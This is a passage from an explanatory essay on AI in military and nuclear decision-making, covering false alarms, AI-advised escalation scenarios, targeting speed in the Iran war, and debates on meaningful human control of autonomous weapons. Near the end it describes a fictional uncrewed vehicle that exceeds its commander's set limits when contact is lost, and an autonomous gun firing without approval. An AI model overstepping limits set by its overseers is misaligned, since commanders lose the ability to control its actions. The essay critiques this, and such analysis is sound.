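Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report it, and he could not launch anything. Senior officers could have compared the alarm with radar data, and only the country's leaders could decide to retaliate. Popular accounts often exaggerate what Petrov decided. The introduction to Rodriguez's interview with Paul Scharre, for example, suggests that reporting an attack would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory strike. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the leaders would have fired because of a satellite alarm alone. Still, a mistaken report would have left them with less time and a stronger expectation of an attack, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

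The American false alarms were easier to resolve than Petrov's, which came from an error in the satellite itself. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live warning system in Colorado. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes, though fighter aircraft had already taken off. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made screens show changing numbers of incoming missiles. The sensors again showed no attack, but bomber crews had started their engines. Both times, the sensors were working and only the computers that passed on their data were faulty, so officers could resolve the alarm by checking the sensors directly.

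How credible an alarm is also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, a chance of 1 in 365 each day. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being real. If two countries are already at war and the chance of a nuclear attack that day is 1 in 100, the same alarm has about a 79 percent chance of being real. Officers who would dismiss a false alarm in peacetime could therefore believe the same one during a war.

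### How conventional weapons could shorten the decision

Some satellites, radars and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country might attack a radar because it guides air defences, without meaning to threaten its enemy's nuclear weapons. But if the radar also warns of nuclear attack, the enemy loses part of the evidence it would need to dismiss a false alarm, and it may suspect that a nuclear strike is coming. Fast targeting adds to this danger because a staff that goes through 1,000 targets in a day has little time to find out whether a communications bunker also carries nuclear orders.

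Such attacks have already happened. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's nuclear warning system. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. One airbase that India struck is close to the headquarters responsible for Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Neither attack led to nuclear retaliation. But Russia had little reason to think that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, was preparing a nuclear strike, and it might react less calmly if American missiles destroyed the same radar.

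A cyberattack would be harder to interpret than a drone strike because the victim might not know who was responsible. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue. They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

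Faster tracking could also threaten mobile missiles, whose launchers survive by moving and hiding. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If better software raised that chance to 99 percent, and each launcher's outcome were independent of the others, there would be a 60 percent chance that none survived.

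The enemy would still face a 40 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which should deter almost any government. But the owner of the launchers might not want to depend on that. It could adopt launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. The Pentagon believes that China, which has many mobile missiles, is already developing the ability to launch on warning. No country has publicly shown that it can track mobile launchers this well, and decoys and tunnels make the task harder. But fear of such tracking could be enough to shorten an owner's decision time.

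### Advice that leaders cannot check

Software can also influence a nuclear decision by predicting for leaders what an enemy is about to do. Price and colleagues show how this might happen in a fictional crisis set in 2024. The United States and China each have a system that interprets events and recommends actions, but neither system can order an attack. China also lets its software make some preparations automatically, such as activating military supply systems.

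| Time on 17 May 2024 | Event in the story |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship carrying secret weapons, which sinks |
| 04:47 | The American system reports that Chinese supply systems are activating and satellites are changing course |
| 05:05 | The Chinese system reports a surge in American military communications |
| 05:15 | On their system's advice, American leaders raise the alert level and order a show of force |
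| 05:20 | On their system's advice, Chinese leaders authorise a limited strike before the expected American attack |
| 7 seconds later | The American system warns that missiles will land in the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 06:24 | The fighting has stopped and millions of people are dead |

Each system reports many facts correctly but misidentifies the other side's precautions as preparations to attack. The Chinese leaders have five minutes between the American order and their own. They could ask whether American forces are moving, but they have no quick way to check whether the software's explanation for the movement is correct.

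In the 1980s, the Soviet Union ran a similar programme called VRYAN, Scharre told Rodriguez. It collected possible signs of an American surprise attack, including the amount of blood in blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they supplied bad data. A modern system would also have no past examples of such an attack to learn from, Scharre said. Engineers can test a program that recognises trucks on thousands of pictures of trucks, but they have no comparable way to test a program that reports a 70 percent chance of nuclear war.

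The head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He said they were used to interpret large amounts of data, a description that could cover anything from maintenance records to missile warnings.

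### How better sensing could lengthen the decision

The American false alarms are also an argument for faster machines, because officers ended them by comparing one source with another. In the earlier wartime example, the alarm had a 79 percent chance of being real. If a second, independent sensor that misses only 1 percent of real attacks detects nothing, that chance falls to about 4 percent. A leader who learned this in two minutes instead of ten would be much safer.

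Nuclear warning differs from ordinary targeting in another helpful way, because leaders can keep the time that software saves. In ordinary targeting, a headquarters that saves three minutes on one truck can use them on the next. When software confirms a missile attack three minutes sooner, there is no next target to take up that time, so the president in the first table would have 11 minutes instead of eight.

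Some of that improvement would come from fairly ordinary changes. The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* quotes a defence-company executive who wants to share satellite warnings through a cloud network, so that scattered command posts receive them at the same time. He has a commercial interest in the idea, but it doesn't require software to judge what an enemy intends. Better surveillance may also make surprise attacks harder to prepare. Scharre points out that American intelligence saw Russian forces gathering before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

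Quicker warnings are useful only if they are reliable enough for the decision that depends on them. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) describes American rules for regional missile warnings, which allow some false warnings to alert people sooner. That tradeoff makes sense for troops who only have to take shelter. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles needs much stronger evidence, and should use any time saved to obtain it.

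### What nuclear powers have pledged

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official invited China and Russia to make a similar pledge, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that it was the first time China had made this statement. The pledge is a political statement that does not define human control or provide a way to verify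 it. It also covers less than the 2022 commitment, because it mentions only the decision and not the information behind it.

A year later the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system for nuclear weapons, in the non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The committee that first considered the text approved it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN record, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it. Governments that promise to keep people in charge of a launch may still want to automate other parts of the system.

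American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject in 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would presumably include a nuclear strike, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not quote him mentioning nuclear weapons. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

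On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

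Both governments in the story by Price and colleagues would have kept the 2024 pledge, because people made every decision to attack. Kimball says keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools their nuclear forces use, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Rivals would find these firebreaks as hard to verify as other limits on software.

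## When acting faster helps, and when it does not

Faster confirmation of a nuclear attack gives a president more time to think. Supporters of machine speed claim several other benefits and have good evidence for some of them. It is much less clear that speed wins wars, and several sceptics are serving or retired officers.

### Missile defence, brief openings and safer crews

The best argument for speed is missile defence, where waiting for a person's approval may result in the loss of a ship and its crew. US officials say defenders intercepted more than 1,500 missiles and 6,000 drones in the Iran war, according to Ground News' *Has Trump Achieved His Goals in the War with Iran?* Those totals don't show how many interceptions left too little time for a person to approve them, and slow drones usually leave minutes for approval.

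Some attacks also got through. According to an essay in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, an Iranian drone exploded on the first night of the war inside Al Minhad, an airbase in the United Arab Emirates that housed at least 80 Australian personnel, all of whom survived. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran also hit radars and satellite communications at American bases. Fast reactions are of little use to a defence that has lost its radar. The need to stop a missile within seconds is also not a reason to rush a strike on a bunker.

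Speed also helps against targets that appear only briefly. In 1991, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before American forces could hit them, as Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau of the US Army writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). Striking quickly can also spare civilians. Suppose a launcher leaves a village, spends four minutes on an empty road and then enters a town. An army that needs ten minutes to strike must hit it in the town or let it go, but one that needs three can hit it on the road.

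But an army can also use this ability to strike when civilians are close. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said that other software alerted the army when a marked man entered his home. Civilians benefit from faster targeting only if commanders use it to strike away from civilians. Hurrying also leaves less time to check the target, and Fecteau points out that a weapon can hit its coordinates perfectly even when the intelligence behind them is wrong.

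Speed can protect an attacker's own forces too. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that General Conley's automated system got threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from at least 20 minutes. The benefit is large and has few drawbacks, because nobody has to approve a strike sooner.

The essay in The Cove goes further, arguing that at the pace of recent American operations a person in the loop becomes "a bottleneck" rather than a decision-maker, and that Australia will slow its ally down if it keeps working by hand. It calculates that reviewers had less than 48 seconds per target at the start of the Iran war, apparently by dividing 12 hours by 900 strikes. But several people can review targets at once, so each reviewer may have had longer. The essay also describes a "90-second war", though it acknowledges in a note that the Pentagon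 has never confirmed the figure. Its concern about allies is more persuasive. If Australian officers need two hours to check a target that American forces will strike within an hour, the check will finish too late to affect the attack.

### Fear, anger and fatigue

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or panic, and it wouldn't necessarily distort new evidence to fit its expectations, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Before firing, it could also combine information from more sources than a person could in the same time, and it could report soldiers who break the rules.

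Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Very angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with little anger.

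These figures are good evidence that war makes people behave badly, but they don't show that a machine would choose targets better. A weapon that selects its own targets wouldn't replace the soldier who kicks someone at a checkpoint. Arkin also cites interviews from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of men said they had fired at enemy positions. Historians have questioned those interviews. If they are even roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to fire also saves lives, and a machine would not have that reluctance.

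Most of Arkin's reasons have little to do with speed, and the first is an argument for patience. A robot loses the advantage of patience if its owners program it to fire at the first sign of danger.

Arkin admits that daunting problems remain, including how software could tell fighters from civilians and who would be responsible for its actions. Software without emotions may also carry out a reckless policy, because removing emotion does not make the rules of engagement stricter. Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology, argues in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias did.

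In a later debate, Arkin said he did not favour lethal autonomous weapons and hoped nobody would ever need them. He wanted research on them because he found the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Researchers would have to compare machines and soldiers in the same situations to settle his claim.

### What happens to the time saved

Suppose a target will stay within reach for ten minutes. If people need eight minutes to analyse the data, the commander has two left to decide. Software that does the analysis in one minute leaves nine. But if it finds several targets in that minute, the commander has to divide the nine minutes among them.

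| Targets in the same ten minutes | Time to decide on each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 5 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 9 | 1 minute |

The commander could therefore take on four targets instead of one and still have slightly more time for each than before. With five or more, each gets less time than before, so speed is compatible with care only if someone limits the number of targets.

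*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, gives the most encouraging account of what staffs do with the extra time. Pfaff observed the 18th Airborne Corps' experiments with targeting software over four years. He writes that staff spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time testing what it means. In his invented example, software detects that enemy vehicles have spread out in an odd pattern. Soldiers then consider whether the vehicles are a feint or protecting something valuable, and look for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either explanation.

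Other evidence suggests that armed forces use much of the time saved to process more targets, as with the officer whose approvals reportedly rose from 30 to 80 an hour. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI said the faster tempo in Iran put commanders under "a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". The reported rush to supply targets before the Minab strike also supports this.

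How armed forces measure success could add to the pressure to act quickly. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that research has identified time as the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting. By that measure, a team that spends five more minutes checking a building has done worse. Crifasi also wants army doctrine to specify points at which a person must intervene, which would protect some time for review.

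Senior officers can also use up the time saved. In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) cite reports that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. They warn that leaders who can see so much of the battlefield may be tempted to interfere in every tactical decision. They also cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A commander with nine minutes might therefore do better to find out who last checked the building than to open more video feeds.

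None of this evidence measures average review times before and after the software arrived. It suggests that staffs can use the time the software saves to think when they have few targets, but are likely to lose that time when commanders want a long list struck quickly.

### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and his co-author Jon Lindsay doubt that replacing people with AI will simply speed up war. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which they match to the four steps of Boyd's OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as working out from a photograph that a truck is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what is worth achieving and what to sacrifice for it.

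Machine learning has made prediction much easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase the need for judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. If software finds 100 launchers instead of 10, someone has to decide whether each one is worth a missile and the risk to people nearby.

They expect machines to do best where data is plentiful and people can say in advance exactly what they want.

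| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A Phalanx gun on the open sea can safely act fast because its task is clear and it has plenty of radar data. In Minab, commanders also had a clear goal, to destroy naval facilities, but their data on the school was years out of date.

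Pfaff similarly distinguishes puzzles from mysteries, a distinction he takes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle because it has a right answer that more data can help find. An enemy's intentions are a mystery, and more data may not reveal them. Even the outcome may not show whether the software's advice was good, since a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

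Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before armed forces used large language models to plan attacks. Maven now reportedly evaluates the legal grounds for a strike, which is closer to judgement than recognising a truck is. Their argument still holds if the software only advises and people make the important decisions. But it shows only that human judgement will be needed, and armed forces may not allow enough time for it.

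Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever enemy to change the problem when AI becomes good at solving it. The enemy might feed the software false data, spread disinformation or try to divide an alliance. Wars could therefore become longer and less decisive even as individual attacks get faster.

### Weapons, permission and accurate data

An attack also requires weapons and permission, which faster targeting doesn't provide. Suppose a headquarters can nominate 1,000 targets a day, but it has enough aircraft and missiles for only 300, and political leaders will approve only 200. It will strike 200 a day even if it doubles its nominations.

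With faster targeting, a military can also run short of weapons sooner. Task & Purpose reports that the US military used more than 2,000 munitions in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. At that rate, a stock of 10,000 would last less than three weeks. In an article about the April ceasefire, PolitiFact called the American arsenal "now-depleted". In May, Ruthven (2026) also wrote in *What has the Iran war achieved?* that missile stockpiles had shrunk. Software that chooses weapons well can reduce waste, but factories still take months or years to build replacement missiles.

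Speed cannot correct bad data either. Lindsay gives the example of Igloo White, an American operation in the Vietnam War that sent intelligence to a central computer to direct airstrikes on supply routes. Vietnamese decoys often misled it. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an intelligence mistake.

### Whether faster targeting brought results in Iran

By military measures, the air campaign achieved a great deal. The Washington Institute reports that, according to Admiral Cooper, American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Before the war, Iran had between 2,500 and 6,000 ballistic missiles. About a month into the war, American sources estimated that a third of the arsenal had gone and that another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried, according to Sullivan (2026),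 in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*

President Trump also wanted to stop Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. In June, Iran's nuclear programme was still largely intact, according to Daily Dispatch's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026). Iran's government had also survived and could still threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. In May, Spetalnick (2026) asked in a Reuters article whether Trump was losing the war even though he might have won nearly every battle.

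Trump forecast that the war would last four or five weeks (Price, 2026, *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war*). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait and that more tankers were under attack. Trump argues that an American naval blockade is choking Iran's economy and that he doesn't need a deal. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace", which now looks premature because the two sides are still fighting.

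Iran's conduct partly fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that an enemy would change the problem its opponent has to solve. Iran could not stop the airstrikes, so it put pressure on shipping, where a few drones or mines can frighten tanker owners even after thousands of successful strikes. But Iran had threatened to close the strait for decades, so this was not a new response to AI.

The target list is better evidence that a lack of speed did not hold the campaign back. In July, Cooper told officials in Washington that the list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. If American forces had nearly run out of targets and Iran still hadn't given in, going through the list faster would only have exhausted it sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

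Cooper and Feldstein can both be right, because Cooper was judging the damage to Iran's forces and Feldstein the political result. The war shows that a military can strike targets at an exceptional rate for weeks without getting the settlement its government wants. Speed may still have helped, because a slower campaign might have let Iran hide more launchers and fire more missiles. Perhaps no amount of bombing could have achieved all of Trump's aims.

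Larry Lewis, the adviser on civilian harm, thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results. He told O'Connor that without that check, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Checking results is the last step of the kill chain, and a headquarters that mainly counts targets struck can easily neglect it. Lewis adds that militaries don't get software features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

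### From a loop to a straight line

A lack of feedback also worries Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College. White (2026) argues that armed forces are replacing Boyd's loop with a one-way path that he calls "predict-act", and that this is happening in three stages:

1. Software merges observing and orienting into instant recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from its radar and cameras into one picture on the pilot's visor.
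2. Software starts to forecast what the enemy will do next, so that commanders can prepare for it.
3. The system acts automatically when its confidence in a prediction passes a preset level. A person chooses that level in advance but makes no decision between the prediction and the action.

In Boyd's loop, people see the results of their actions and revise their understanding. White fears that a predict-act system will lose this ability to correct itself. It may predict an attack without understanding why the enemy would attack, and an enemy who learns what triggers the system could provoke it with false signals.

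The description doesn't quite fit White's own example of the Phalanx gun, which tracks its bullets and corrects its aim. The gun gets feedback only on whether it is hitting the object, not on whether the crew was right to let it fire at such objects. A reader commenting on the article raises a related objection. Because orientation shapes every other step in Boyd's loop, software that merges orientation with observation may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. If so, the problem is more serious than White suggests, because people could lose the habit of questioning their assumptions well before a machine is allowed to fire.

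White wants commanders to demand near-certainty before a system acts in a tense standoff, but to accept less when they are defending against a fast attack. A simple formula shows why. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is a real threat. On average, firing does less harm than waiting when

*p* > harm of firing wrongly ÷ (harm of firing wrongly + harm of missing a real attack)

If missing an attack would be nine times as bad as firing wrongly, the system should fire when *p* is above 10 percent. If firing wrongly would be nine times as bad, perhaps because it could start a war, the system should fire only when *p* is above 90 percent.

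The formula works only if the software's confidence score matches the real probability. The score is least reliable in situations unlike those in the training data, and a clever enemy will try to create such situations. White therefore recommends that specialist teams try to fool their own side's systems, and that restraint be the default response to uncertainty. He also wants commanders to have their staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind randomly selected machine-generated plans, which would use some of the time the software saved.

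## What meaningful human control requires when no one can intervene in time

A commander who sets the confidence level at which a weapon fires makes a decision, but not about any particular attack. People who call for "meaningful human control" disagree over whether setting this level is enough. The question is hardest for weapons like a ship's missile defence, because nobody has time to correct them once an attack begins.

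### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which the British campaign group Article 36 criticised its own government. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 replied that a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. A promise of "human control" therefore rules out almost nothing unless the government explains how much control it means.

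The group Article 36 wanted the people who plan and launch an attack to have adequate information about the area, the reasons for proposing each target and the likely effects. A person should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible should be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but the group held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

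*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop and approves every shot, but has no grounds for refusing one.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than any definition of it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. This left unclear whether they wanted control of the weapon, of its most important functions or of each attack. Governments later agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons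 Systems* that the agreement goes no further.

### Four accounts of control and one gun

Suppose a frigate is passing through a strait during a war. At midnight its captain learns that missile batteries on the coast are active. The captain bars the Phalanx gun from firing in the direction where the ship's helicopter is flying, then switches the gun to automatic. Forty minutes later the gun detects a missile and destroys it before anyone aboard can judge what it is.

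Whether this meets Article 36's requirements depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole night's defence is one attack, the captain started it with a positive action and knew the surroundings. If each burst of fire is a separate attack, nobody took any action to start this burst. Article 36 noted that people who defend the use of such guns rely on the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and for how long they run. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set the location or duration.

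Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already used. At least 30 countries had supervised defences like the Phalanx, and the two thought that a definition which outlawed them had little chance of adoption. They arrived at three conditions:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
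- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The frigate meets these conditions if its captain knows what flies in the strait and how the gun identifies threats. This is unsurprising, since Horowitz and Scharre drew the conditions partly from weapons they already considered to be under control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, however, would probably fail the last condition. A person decided to fire, but the crew's instructors had given it little practice at recognising false alarms.

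In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set one condition for the weapon and one for the people behind it. *Tracking* requires the weapon to respond to those people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the weapon to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

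They illustrate tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different. The frigate's captain wants to destroy objects that are attacking the ship, while the gun responds to speed and course. Far out at sea, these nearly always coincide. In a strait with an airport on one shore, an aircraft in trouble might fly fast towards the ship, and the gun would fire even though the captain would have no reason to destroy the aircraft.

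The same gun in the same mode can thus be under control in one place and not in another. The navy could restore control without changing the software, for instance by keeping civil aircraft out of the area. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars could have their own lanes.

Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. The engineers may know which aircraft the gun would mistake for missiles, but assume that captains will handle the problem. The captain may accept full responsibility for the gun, but overestimate its abilities because of poor training. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the gun is not under meaningful human control.

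Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate concentrates too much on the person at the weapon. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that draws on her conversations with more than 50 practitioners, she describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies to the right area and probably never sees the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

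The pilot does little more than the person with the fire button, yet few officers would call the strike uncontrolled. Ekelhof concludes that control is "distributed" among the many people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, and that one should ask whether the armed force as a whole controls its important decisions. On the frigate, those people would include the captain, the engineers who chose the speeds that trigger the gun, the staff who wrote the rules for automatic mode and the intelligence officers who reported on air traffic.

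This is probably the most realistic description of how armed forces work. But someone chose the compound that was bombed, whereas nobody chose the object that the frigate's gun destroyed, however many people made decisions beforehand.

### Setting limits beforehand or judging each attack

Some scholars think that people can exercise all the necessary control in advance. Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch an autonomous weapon. On this view, commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who use it anywhere else are clearly to blame.

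Some existing weapons fit this description, such as the artillery shells Article 36 discusses, which search for a target as they come down over an area the commander has chosen. Each shell's sensors look for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is there. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* similarly proposes judging control by time, geography and "discernment". An early decision can also be better than a late one, because a captain who spends an hour studying air routes learns more than an officer who has two seconds to look at a radar symbol.

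The commander's information about the area goes out of date. Article 36 points out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine. Suppose the area is empty when the commander checks it, and civilian vehicles then enter at random, on average one an hour.

| Time the weapon stays active | Chance that at least one civilian vehicle enters |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 39% |
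| 2 hours | 86% |
| 10 hours | More than 99.9% |

The commander may have been equally careful in every case, but after ten hours the judgement no longer matches conditions in the area. Article 36 also fears that the limits will gradually loosen as armed forces cite better sensors to justify wider areas and longer periods of operation.

Others insist that someone must judge each attack. Article 36 calls for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". The philosopher Peter Asaro wants a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. ICRAC, the researchers' group that favours limits, said in 2014 that a commander needs enough time to deliberate about the target and a way to call off the attack quickly.

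Their case goes beyond accuracy. Commanders must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and no formula defines "excessive". Article 36 argues that such rules have force because people who could break them choose to follow them, so leaving the choice to software would change the nature of the law. Many members of the public share some of this unease. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

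A rule that someone must judge each attack would, if applied strictly, require switching off the frigate's gun, which might get the crew killed. A looser version would have an officer approve each burst within a second or two, which is no different from pressing a fire button. Horowitz and Scharre add that ICRAC's standard is an ideal rarely if ever met in war. People have used weapons without full knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and they couldn't call back a rock once they had launched it. The comparison is only partly fair, because autonomous weapons also select their own targets.

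Much of the disagreement disappears if the object really is a missile. Destroying a missile usually kills nobody, so the main question is whether the object is one, and the captain can reduce that doubt beforehand by finding out what else flies nearby. With people, vehicles or crewed aircraft, identifying the target is not enough. A soldier may be surrendering or a truck may be carrying the wounded, and a commander cannot find that out by setting limits the evening before.

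Control exercised in advance is most convincing when the commander can say, when activating the weapon, what else it might attack in the area and why none of those things is likely to appear. If the commander can't, someone has to look at each target. If there is no time for that, the commander can only decide whether to use the weapon there at all.

### Commanding instead of controlling

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), researchers in Australia, would replace the word "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that direct control cancels the speed that armed forces want from autonomous systems, and that continuous control needs radio links that an enemy will attack. They would have commanders treat a machine somewhat like a junior officer under "mission command", a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose, the desired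 result and the limits, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues credit the phrase "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who was inspired by the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of an uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier away from a battle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. When its message does not get through, the vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards. They present this as initiative in the service of the commander's intent, which seems reasonable for an ambulance.

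The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. The vehicle exceeded its authority because it had lost contact, which is when its limits matter most. If the frigate's gun required approval to fire in a certain direction but fired anyway because nobody responded, most people would say that the captain had lost control of it.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can't share the mutual trust that mission command depends on. Engineers would also have to express a commander's intent in a form the machine can act on, and nobody yet has a good way to measure whether the machine interprets that intent correctly. A Phalanx needs none of this because it follows fixed rules, so for such weapons the proposal is close to setting limits beforehand. Future weapons would have to work out what a commander would have wanted, which is much harder than measuring an object's speed.

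### Who answers for a mistake

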